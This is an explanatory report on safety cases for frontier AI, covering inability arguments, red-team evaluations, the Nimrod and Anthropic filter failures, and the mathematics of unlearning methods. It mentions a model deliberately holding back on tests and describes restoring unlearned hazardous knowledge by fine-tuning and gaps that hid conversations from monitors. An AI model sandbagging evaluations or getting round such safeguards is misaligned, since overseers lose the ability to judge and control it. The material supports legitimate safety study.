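An inability argument also has to account for changes after release. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a model that keeps learning from its users might pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Other people may also build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. The developer can forecast these gains, or it can keep retesting the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, which works only if the weights are secure.

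Google DeepMind's commercial interests also work against this premise. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so the company will be trying to build an ability that its safety case depends on the model lacking. They recommend that the developer explain which observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

A developer relying on a red team has to specify the likely attackers, their resources and their motivation. A small group of testers will not find the best scaffolding for every task. A foreign intelligence service may have a private collection of software flaws to train on, and attackers have good reason to keep their improvements secret.

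Whether a model counts as unable to carry out an attack depends partly on how many times the attacker can try. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level cybersecurity challenges. A well-funded attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws could afford that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

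### The margin of safety

Since the developer can't predict every improvement, Clymer and colleagues want it to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is still far from the dangerous capability. One way to measure this is to test easier versions of the dangerous task. For an attack on a computer network, the versions might run as follows:

1. Explain a flaw in a short program when told where it is.
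2. Find the flaw without being told.
3. Find a flaw in a larger practice system and use it to break in.
4. Take over a simulated company network, which requires many steps in the right order.
5. Take over a real network while its defenders try to stop the attack.

If a model can do only the first two, it would still be two levels short of a real attack even if better tools raised it by one level. A model that can already take over the simulated network has almost no margin left. The developer would need great confidence in its tests and forecasts, because a modest error in either could mean that the model is already dangerous.

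A score of zero gives little indication of how far a model is from having a capability unless the model is also tested on easier versions of the task. In Wallace and colleagues' simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints, so only the versions with hints could distinguish a nearly capable model from one that was far from capable.

This way of measuring the margin can mislead when a developer has used unlearning. It works for an ordinary model because ability at the easy and hard versions tends to grow together. An unlearned model may fail even elementary questions about dangerous viruses, which looks like a wide margin, yet still excel at chemistry, general biology and experimental design. If a few hours of training would restore the missing virology, the margin is very thin. It makes more sense to measure such a model's margin as the data, computing power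 and time an attacker would need to restore the capability.

### One branch of a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks in the Claims Arguments Evidence notation. Most of the testing in the template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Software can score these challenges by checking whether the solver found the string.

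The table follows one branch of the template, from a way of causing harm down to a test result.

| Step | What the developer claims | Possible support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | Earlier threat research, outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
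| Proxy task | The model stays below the apprentice level on two sets of challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | Expert judgment, trials with people of known skill | Evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly; combined scores hide some skills |
| Evaluation setting | An automated test with some human oversight is a suitable way to measure this | Expert input, comparison with existing practice | An attacker uses the model in a way that the test doesn't represent |
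| Result | The model did not beat the apprentice baseline, and the testers got its best performance | Scores, transcripts, independent review, results of fine-tuning | Attackers have better data or tools; the model holds back |

The branch concerns a technical non-expert because Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the least demanding ways to cause harm. If a model can't raise a beginner to the level of an apprentice, it is unlikely to be much use in more sophisticated attacks. This reasoning is sensible about skill but barely addresses scale. A skilled criminal might use a mediocre model to run the same simple attack against thousands of targets, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template needs more work on this.

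Developers also need evidence for the apprentice level. Goemans and colleagues would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges using only internet search, so that the developer knows which scores correspond to real help. They admit that study volunteers may not try as hard as criminals do, which could set the baseline too low or too high.

The whole branch also covers only known kinds of attack, since developers can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer monitors how people use the model and keeps an emergency plan for taking it offline. That part of the template relies on the developer's control over the model, so it isn't strictly an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues note that monitoring may come too late for models that people can download.

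### The cyber argument for leading models in 2026

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template, developers mostly defended their current systems by arguing that they lacked dangerous capabilities. Developers of the leading models can no longer make this argument about cybersecurity.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed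 the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

UC Today reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85 per cent of the challenges AISI classes as "Apprentice", about the same as other frontier models. AISI's Apprentice level may not match the one in the template, but a developer could hardly argue that a model able to solve most expert challenges would not help a beginner.

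AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results don't show whether Mythos Preview could take over a well-protected company. This uncertainty doesn't make the claim in the table more credible, because that claim is about helping a non-expert, which is a much easier task.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had a Critical cyber capability. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical level. The company believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

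OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks the dangerous capability, so its case for releasing the model has to rely on restrictions. These also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may mistake ordinary work for misuse. When the safeguards flag an action, ChatGPT users may have to review it, while for API customers the task stops.

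Inability arguments may still work for weaker models, such as gpt-oss when OpenAI tested it. It looks doubtful that unlearning could make them work again for the strongest models in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses, and a model that gets better at long programming projects will tend to overcome them and become a better attacker too. A developer can't remove persistence and good time management without ruining the product. Unlearning looks more promising in biology, where an attacker may depend more on specialised facts that most users never need.

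### How Clymer and colleagues rate unlearning

Clymer and colleagues, who are considering AI systems that act on their own, classify unlearning as a control argument rather than an inability argument. The developer removes facts by filtering the training data or by unlearning after training, then fine-tunes the system on related questions and answers to check whether it relearns the facts.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates each type of argument on how soon a developer could use it, how much confidence it could give at best, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. For unlearning, the ratings in the passage's heading differ from those in its text.

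| | Rating in the heading | Rating in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Moderate | Moderate to strong |
| Maximum strength | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Scalability | Strong | Strong |

On Clymer and colleagues' scale, a developer can combine a moderate argument with others of similar strength to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, but can use a weak argument only to supplement stronger ones. Unlearning is not enough on its own in either case, because it leaves general skills such as persuasion in place.

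One argument for unlearning is that it is highly scalable, because some plans require particular facts however capable the system is. For instance, it may be impossible to attack a server without knowing something about its operating system. This argument seems too optimistic for a system that can look things up or experiment. A capable attacker who doesn't know which operating system a server runs will usually try to find out, and an AI system with internet access could do the same.

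The ratings apply less directly to human attackers, who may need the missing facts more but can also retrain a copy of the model outside the developer's control.

### Inability and safeguards

Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of virology, and the model then fails every proxy task. A red team fine-tunes the model on a few hundred virology questions, and it passes. The developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the capability, because the argument requires the model to fail even after fine-tuning. Relearning experiments have recovered removed knowledge from many models in roughly this way.

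The developer might reply that its customers have no way to fine-tune the model. If so, the unlearning may still be useful, but the developer is now making a safeguard argument. Customers can't use the capability because the developer has kept them away from the weights, so it has to show that it can keep doing so, taking into account thieves, dishonest employees and the possibility that it will later decide to offer fine-tuning. For the same reason, Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition for every control argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* similarly distinguishes claims about what a model is capable of from claims about the constraints on it.

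With enough data and computing power, an attacker could teach virology to a model that had never seen any, so the requirement to fail after fine-tuning may be too strict for any model to meet. Clymer and colleagues limit the requirement by asking whether developers can "quickly" fine-tune the model to do the tasks, and Wallace and colleagues limit it by giving their imaginary attacker a budget. A developer who claims inability therefore has to say how much training the model withstands and why real attackers couldn't afford more.

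Unlearning can support an inability argument in limited cases. The developer could train its unlearned model and a similar model that never saw the dangerous material on the same virology data. If the unlearned model learns much faster, some of the knowledge was probably still in its weights. If both need the same effort, unlearning has worked about as well as never teaching the material. The developer would still have to show that this effort is beyond an attacker's means, since a generally strong model may learn virology quickly even if it never knew any.

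If a model relearns easily, the value of unlearning depends on who can change the weights. When the developer hosts the model and doesn't offer fine-tuning, unlearning remains useful as long as the weights stay secret. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer also has to stop them from restoring the knowledge. Screening their training data is difficult because a vaccine company may have good reasons to train on the same papers an attacker would choose. The developer could instead rerun the proxy tasks on every customized version and block any that can complete them.

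Companies that build products on a hosted model need to know which of these protections they can rely on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with a fictional robotics company, which found that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model that they could use in their own control arguments. Frontier developers do not currently provide one.

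With open weights, the developer can't restrict fine-tuning, so easily reversed unlearning provides almost no support for a safeguard argument. The developer has to show that a determined attacker couldn't undo the removal, or defend the release on other grounds. OpenAI partly took the second approach with gpt-oss, arguing that the release added little risk because at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of its biology tests. This comparison can hold even if every model in it is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a High or Critical level without any single release looking like a large step.

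## How reviewers judge a safety case, and how safety cases fail

A reviewer's job is to look for defeaters. Suppose a developer reports that, after unlearning, its model scores 26 per cent on a virology exam with four options per question, about what it would get by guessing. The developer concludes that nobody can get dangerous help with viruses from the model.

The score itself may be wrong. For example, the marking software might accept only a single letter as an answer, so if the model started answering in full sentences after retraining, some correct answers would be marked wrong. The developer can settle this doubt about the evidence by reading a sample of the answers and marking the exam again.

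Even if the score is accurate, a reviewer can question whether it supports the conclusion. The exam is a proxy task, and it may not test the help an attacker needs most, such as working out why an experiment failed. Marking the exam again won't resolve this doubt, so the developer needs a different test.

Omissions are harder to find, because the document contains no sentence to disagree with. Here the developer tested the model that its customers use, but it probably also keeps a copy from before the unlearning, which some employees or contractors may be able to access. A reviewer will think of this only if she knows how the company works or makes a habit of asking who else can use the model.

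None of these doubts proves that the model is dangerous. The developer can answer a doubt with new evidence, narrow the claim (to customers only, for instance), or acknowledge that the doubt remains unresolved. In Assurance 2.0, a method devised by safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors record each doubt, or "defeater", in the safety case along with their answer, so the next reviewer can check whether the answer still holds.

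### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a hot air duct.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft wrote its safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. A careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

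BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ approved the work without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork.

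### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages this failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice and trust the evidence that it is, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, early enough to change the design.

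The Nimrod accident fits her account, but it can't show on its own that safety cases make the bias worse. The same people believed the same things about the aircraft and might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. Better evidence is scarce. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, but acknowledge that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

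Safety cases for AI have drawn a similar complaint. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a bad one is merely "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision someone has already made. AI companies are at obvious risk of this because they usually approve their own cases.

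### A false premise at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models, for example, has eight numbered claims, some divided into subclaims, followed by a list of limitations. The report also discloses a serious mistake in the company's earlier assessment of chemical and biological weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, its filters against biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic now believes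 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off logging as well as blocking, so the people monitoring for misuse could not see the conversations.

In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as very low. It later corrected that rating to low. The rating for misalignment also went from very low to low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes that change from the correction. Anthropic attributes the misalignment change to greater uncertainty after other incidents.

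According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the February assessment omitted the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company could have tested its classifiers perfectly and still misjudged the risk, because the tests did not cover conversations that the classifiers never saw.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent through the platforms. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. iXBT reports that the company found no clear malicious use. This is fairly good evidence about what happened, although the search could have missed someone who split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. But it doesn't justify the February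 rating, which was about what could happen while thousands of people had unfiltered access.

Unlearning would have protected better against this mistake, since a flag that turns off a filter doesn't put knowledge back into the weights. But it would have helped only if the contractors were using the unlearned version. A company that loses track of where its filters are running could also lose track of who has which version of a model.

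### Risk cases, outside reviewers and updates

Clymer and colleagues propose countering confirmation bias with a process that resembles a trial. A regulator would review the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. If outsiders write the risk case, they have no product to release and a strong reason to pursue weak points.

Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Part of this dispute arises because "risk case" refers to two different things. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would think about danger, and he wanted them to be shorter and easier to read. Clymer and colleagues want a second document from an opposing side. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against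 Clymer and colleagues' proposal.

An opposing team would probably have helped with the Nimrod, where anyone who read the reports could see the open hazards. It is less clear that one would have found Anthropic's flag, because the team would have needed access to the company's internal systems, or at least the right to ask for a list of every way people can access a model.

Reviewers' access varies a great deal. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an internal review of its February report, some monitoring results and details of a staff survey. METR had also seen five passages that the public version leaves out. METR's review concerned AI systems that automate research, so it did not check the biological classifiers.

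MCNAIR, another outside reviewer, used public evidence to examine Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Its *Review of the CB risk determination* found that most of the case depends on exercises in which people tried to get expert-level ideas and judgment from the model, and the model fell short. As far as MCNAIR could tell, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for this threshold with an earlier model, in May 2026. A reviewer with only published documents can raise doubts like these but can't rerun the exercises to resolve them.

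The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so independence is worth little unless the reviewer does the work. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it. The company did ask its own model, Mythos 5, to review the report. iXBT reports that Mythos 5 judged it mostly candid but found one section more reassuring than the full record allowed, and that Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. This is a useful extra check, but a model the company trained can hardly count as an independent reviewer.

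Safety cases also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes software that updates the case automatically as new test results and monitoring data arrive. A government body or accredited third party would use a second tool to check that the case is complete, the evidence is authentic and the protections still work. A shared registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes.

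Automatic updates would catch a protection whose measured performance declines, but they would not by themselves have caught Anthropic's gap, because the flag stopped the record-keeping they depend on. Unrecorded conversations look the same in the monitoring data as no conversations. To detect the gap, the company would have had to compare the total number of conversations with the number its classifiers had checked.

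### What assurance specialists would change

Feakins and colleagues think the frontier AI literature has a more serious problem than missing reviewers. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, but that record doesn't support safety cases that omit the methods those industries use.

They want tests of a finished AI model to play the same limited role as tests of an aircraft engine. Passengers can rely on an engine because engineers took care over safety at each stage of its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

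Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues, researchers at AISI, for implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect instead that a more powerful and opaque system needs a more careful organisation around it. The Nimrod and Anthropic cases both support this view, since neither failure came from a lack of technical knowledge.

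Under their alternative, the developer first lists hazards, or potential sources of harm. It eliminates each hazard if it can. Otherwise it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A hazard log records every hazard and who has to deal with it. The developer then explains this work in a safety case with three branches, for development, deployment and the period after release.

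Their short example about weapons knowledge shows how much depends on the content of those steps. The hazard is that the training data contains information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They say developers cannot completely design out this hazard because there is so much data. The developer therefore trains the model on human preferences to discourage harmful answers. To reduce the remaining risk, it adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

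Both measures, like other refusal training, leave the knowledge in the weights. The same fine-tuning may remove both, so the second adds less protection than it seems to. In their scheme, elimination comes first, and unlearning is an attempt at elimination after training.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under it, a developer keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The paper offers ALARP as a way to handle harms so severe that even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. But someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, because if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, no cost is ever disproportionate and the developer can never stop.

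The same is true of which harms belong in the case. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. They would like industry standards to settle more of these questions, as an international standard already does for the electronics in cars.

### The BIG argument

Ibrahim Habli (who also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*) and colleagues place the argument about the model inside a larger one about its surroundings. They call the result the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means the developer weighs safety against values such as fairness, privacy and human autonomy. "Integrated" means technical claims connect with social and ethical ones, and "grounded" means the argument follows established safety practice, starting with hazards.

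The argument has four parts, which the authors draw in Goal Structuring Notation:

- The ethics argument explains which trade-offs the developer has made and why the people affected, or their representatives, can accept them.
- The system argument covers everything around the model, such as human oversight, monitoring and backup equipment.
- The argument for a purpose-built model covers AI trained for one task, such as recognising pedestrians, and justifies the data used to train and test it.
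- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them, with evidence from tests, audits and red teams.

In one example, a hospital uses an AI system to recommend treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure can harm a patient whose pressure is already high. Engineers can therefore penalise the model during training when it recommends the drug to such a patient. A reviewer can then trace how the clinical claim about harm and the technical claim about training support each other.

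Habli and colleagues apply the same thinking to biological weapons. A model that explains how to make one causes harm only if someone has the intention and the materials to use the explanation. They prefer to look at the whole system, which would have suited Anthropic's case, where the failure was in the connection between the model and its filters rather than in the model.

The approach is less developed for general-purpose models, which this debate is mostly about. Habli and colleagues have detailed methods for autonomous systems and purpose-built models, but for general-purpose ones they point to preliminary templates by others. A hospital can describe its patients, staff and equipment, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who will download it or what they will connect it to, so the system argument has to cover almost any surroundings.

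### Confidence in numbers and in words

Even after a thorough review, some doubt remains, and the person who decides on release needs to know how much. The obvious way to express it is to give each claim a probability. For example, a reviewer might be 95 per cent confident in each of the three supporting claims in the small tree about biological weapons, and certain that together they imply the top claim.

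If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three claims hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. With ten such claims it would be about 60 per cent. The doubts are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same team may have made the same mistake throughout. The chance that all ten claims hold could be as high as 95 per cent, if they always fail together, or as low as 50 per cent, if no two ever fail together. A reviewer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can't narrow that range.

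The 95 per cent is hard to justify. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of thousands of valves, but nobody has a comparable record of frontier models whose safety cases later proved right or wrong. Omissions are even harder to account for, because a reviewer can't assign a probability to a claim that isn't in the tree. And even a one in a hundred chance that the argument is wrong is far larger than the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used as an objective.

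*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It found that confidence was hard to quantify, but that trying to estimate it exposed ways to improve the safety case. The paper also proposes a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to make the estimates easier to reproduce. In this method, experts give estimates separately, see one another's reasons and then revise. They replaced the experts with language models. Other people can rerun the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage over a private conversation among specialists. But the models may agree because they learned from much the same text, so their agreement is not strong evidence that the estimate is right.

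Safety Integrity Levels, which many industries use, offer a compromise. Engineers assess a risk and then assign the protection against it a level that specifies how reliable the protection must be. Feakins and colleagues compare these levels with AI companies' capability thresholds. The two are only partly alike, because a capability threshold describes how dangerous a model is and doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail.

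Many reviewers express their judgments in words rather than numbers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, judged that tests of Gemini supported one claim moderately and another weakly. Words avoid false precision, but readers may interpret them differently. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

A one-word risk rating may also have to express both how great the danger is and how much the company trusts its own argument. In its assessment of misalignment, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell which of the two judgments changed. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* reports that after Anthropic's biological classifiers failed, the company also thought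 it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

A safety case would be clearer if it gave the estimated risk and the confidence in that estimate separately, and listed the doubts that remain. For an unlearned model, the developer might say that it considers the risk low, that its confidence is moderate, and that nobody has yet tried to restore the missing knowledge with more than a thousand training examples. The last point is the most useful to a reviewer because she can run that test herself.

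## How unlearning changes a trained model

To make a finished model unlearn a subject, a developer trains it a little further with the same kind of algorithm but a different goal.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

Training requires a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the developer wants. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss. Together, these effects make up the gradient. The algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process many times.

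According to *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), most unlearning methods combine two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

- $\theta$ (theta) stands for all the model's weights.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget loss. The developer computes it on the forget set, $D_f$, which is text about the unwanted subject. It falls as the model gets worse at that text.
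- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain loss. The developer computes it on the retain set, $D_r$, which is text the model should handle as well as before. It rises if the model gets worse at that text or starts to process it differently.
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is a positive number that sets how much the retain loss counts.

If $\alpha$ is too small, the model may lose general abilities along with the unwanted ones, and if it is too large, the model may hardly forget anything. Developers try several values to find a compromise. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) compared methods at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retained material by at most 5 per cent.

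The forget set is only a sample of a subject. A developer whose forget set is a few thousand virology papers hopes the model will also get worse at virology that the papers don't mention. The retain loss protects only the abilities that the retain set exercises. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) points out that the two sets usually contain unrelated facts, so nothing in the training teaches a model to separate harmful uses of a concept from harmless ones.

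### Gradient difference

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The usual training loss for that answer is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. This loss is about 0.7 if the model gives the answer a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred.

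Gradient difference puts a minus sign in front of this loss for the forget set and leaves it as it is for the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a set. At each step, the algorithm takes a few examples from each set and adjusts the weights to make the hazardous answers less likely and the ordinary ones more likely. When $\alpha$ is zero, only the first half remains, and the method becomes gradient ascent, which is meant to run training backwards on the text the model should forget.

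Gradient ascent can always keep raising the training loss, because the loss has no upper limit. The loss is about 14 when the probability of an answer is one in a million and about 28 at one in a trillion. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent alone in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They explain that an answer the model has already forgotten continues to change the weights about as much as before.

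Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget two of them, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, with or without a retain loss. A developer would have to stop at the right point, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in when that point comes.

### Negative Preference Optimization

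Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. They adapted it from a common fine-tuning method in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one and does without the preferred answers. Its forget loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \pi_\theta(y|x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

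Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability the original model assigned to the answer, which stays fixed. The ratio $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, so it starts at 1. The positive number $\beta$ (beta) controls how quickly the push weakens. This loss can't fall below zero, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

The gradient of NPO for an answer is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

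$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight changes as follows:

| Probability of the answer, relative to its original value ($r$) | $r^{0.1}$ | Weight in NPO | Weight in gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One thousandth | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One ten-billionth | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |

NPO therefore starts with the same updates as gradient ascent, but each answer's influence on the weights shrinks as the model forgets it. This prevents the runaway updates that cause catastrophic collapse.

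The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls to a ten-billionth of its original value if each of ten tokens becomes ten times less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the weight would be down to 0.002 when the answer reached a thousandth of its original probability, and training might stall too early. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

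NPO slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Their proof doesn't cover language models. In their experiments on TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that met their standard for forgetting a tenth of the dataset's fictitious authors while keeping most of the model's general ability.

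Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 preserved more of the model's general ability. To the researchers' surprise, it also helped the model forget the authors it was meant to forget. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the facts from it. Beyond 2, the forgetting got worse again.

These results are encouraging for privacy but are weaker evidence about weapons knowledge. Unlearning met the standard if a statistical test could not clearly distinguish the unlearned model from one that had never seen those authors. The model had also learned about the authors through fine-tuning shortly beforehand. Virology learned in pre-training may be harder to remove, as Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest.

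### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Gradient difference and NPO both change the probabilities a model assigns to answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which instead changes what happens inside the network before it produces an answer. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU corrupts these activations when the text is hazardous.

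The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Choose one layer, fairly early in the network.
3. Draw a random list of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$, as long as the list of activations at that layer. Scale it to a length of 1 and keep it fixed from then on.
4. Multiply $\mathbf{u}$ by a chosen number, $c$, to get a target.
5. Train the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to the target, while ordinary text produces the same activations as in the frozen copy.

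Step 5 uses these two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x} \big\| h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\|^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x} \big\| h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \big\|^2\right]$$

In both, $x$ is a piece of text, $t$ is a token in it and $n_x$ is the number of tokens. $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations for that token at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ is the same list in the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, as before.

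Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, but suppose a layer had only two and the target was (6, 8). If a token from a virology paper produced activations of (1, 2), their squared distance from the target would be 25 + 36 = 61, and training would move them towards (6, 8). If a token from an encyclopedia article produced (3, 1), training would penalize moving them away from (3, 1).

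The later layers learned to work with the original activations, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that these layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer. Training also makes the activations for different tokens of hazardous text more alike. If the forget loss reached zero, these activations would be identical from that early layer onwards and the model could not tell one virus from another, but real training does not get that far.

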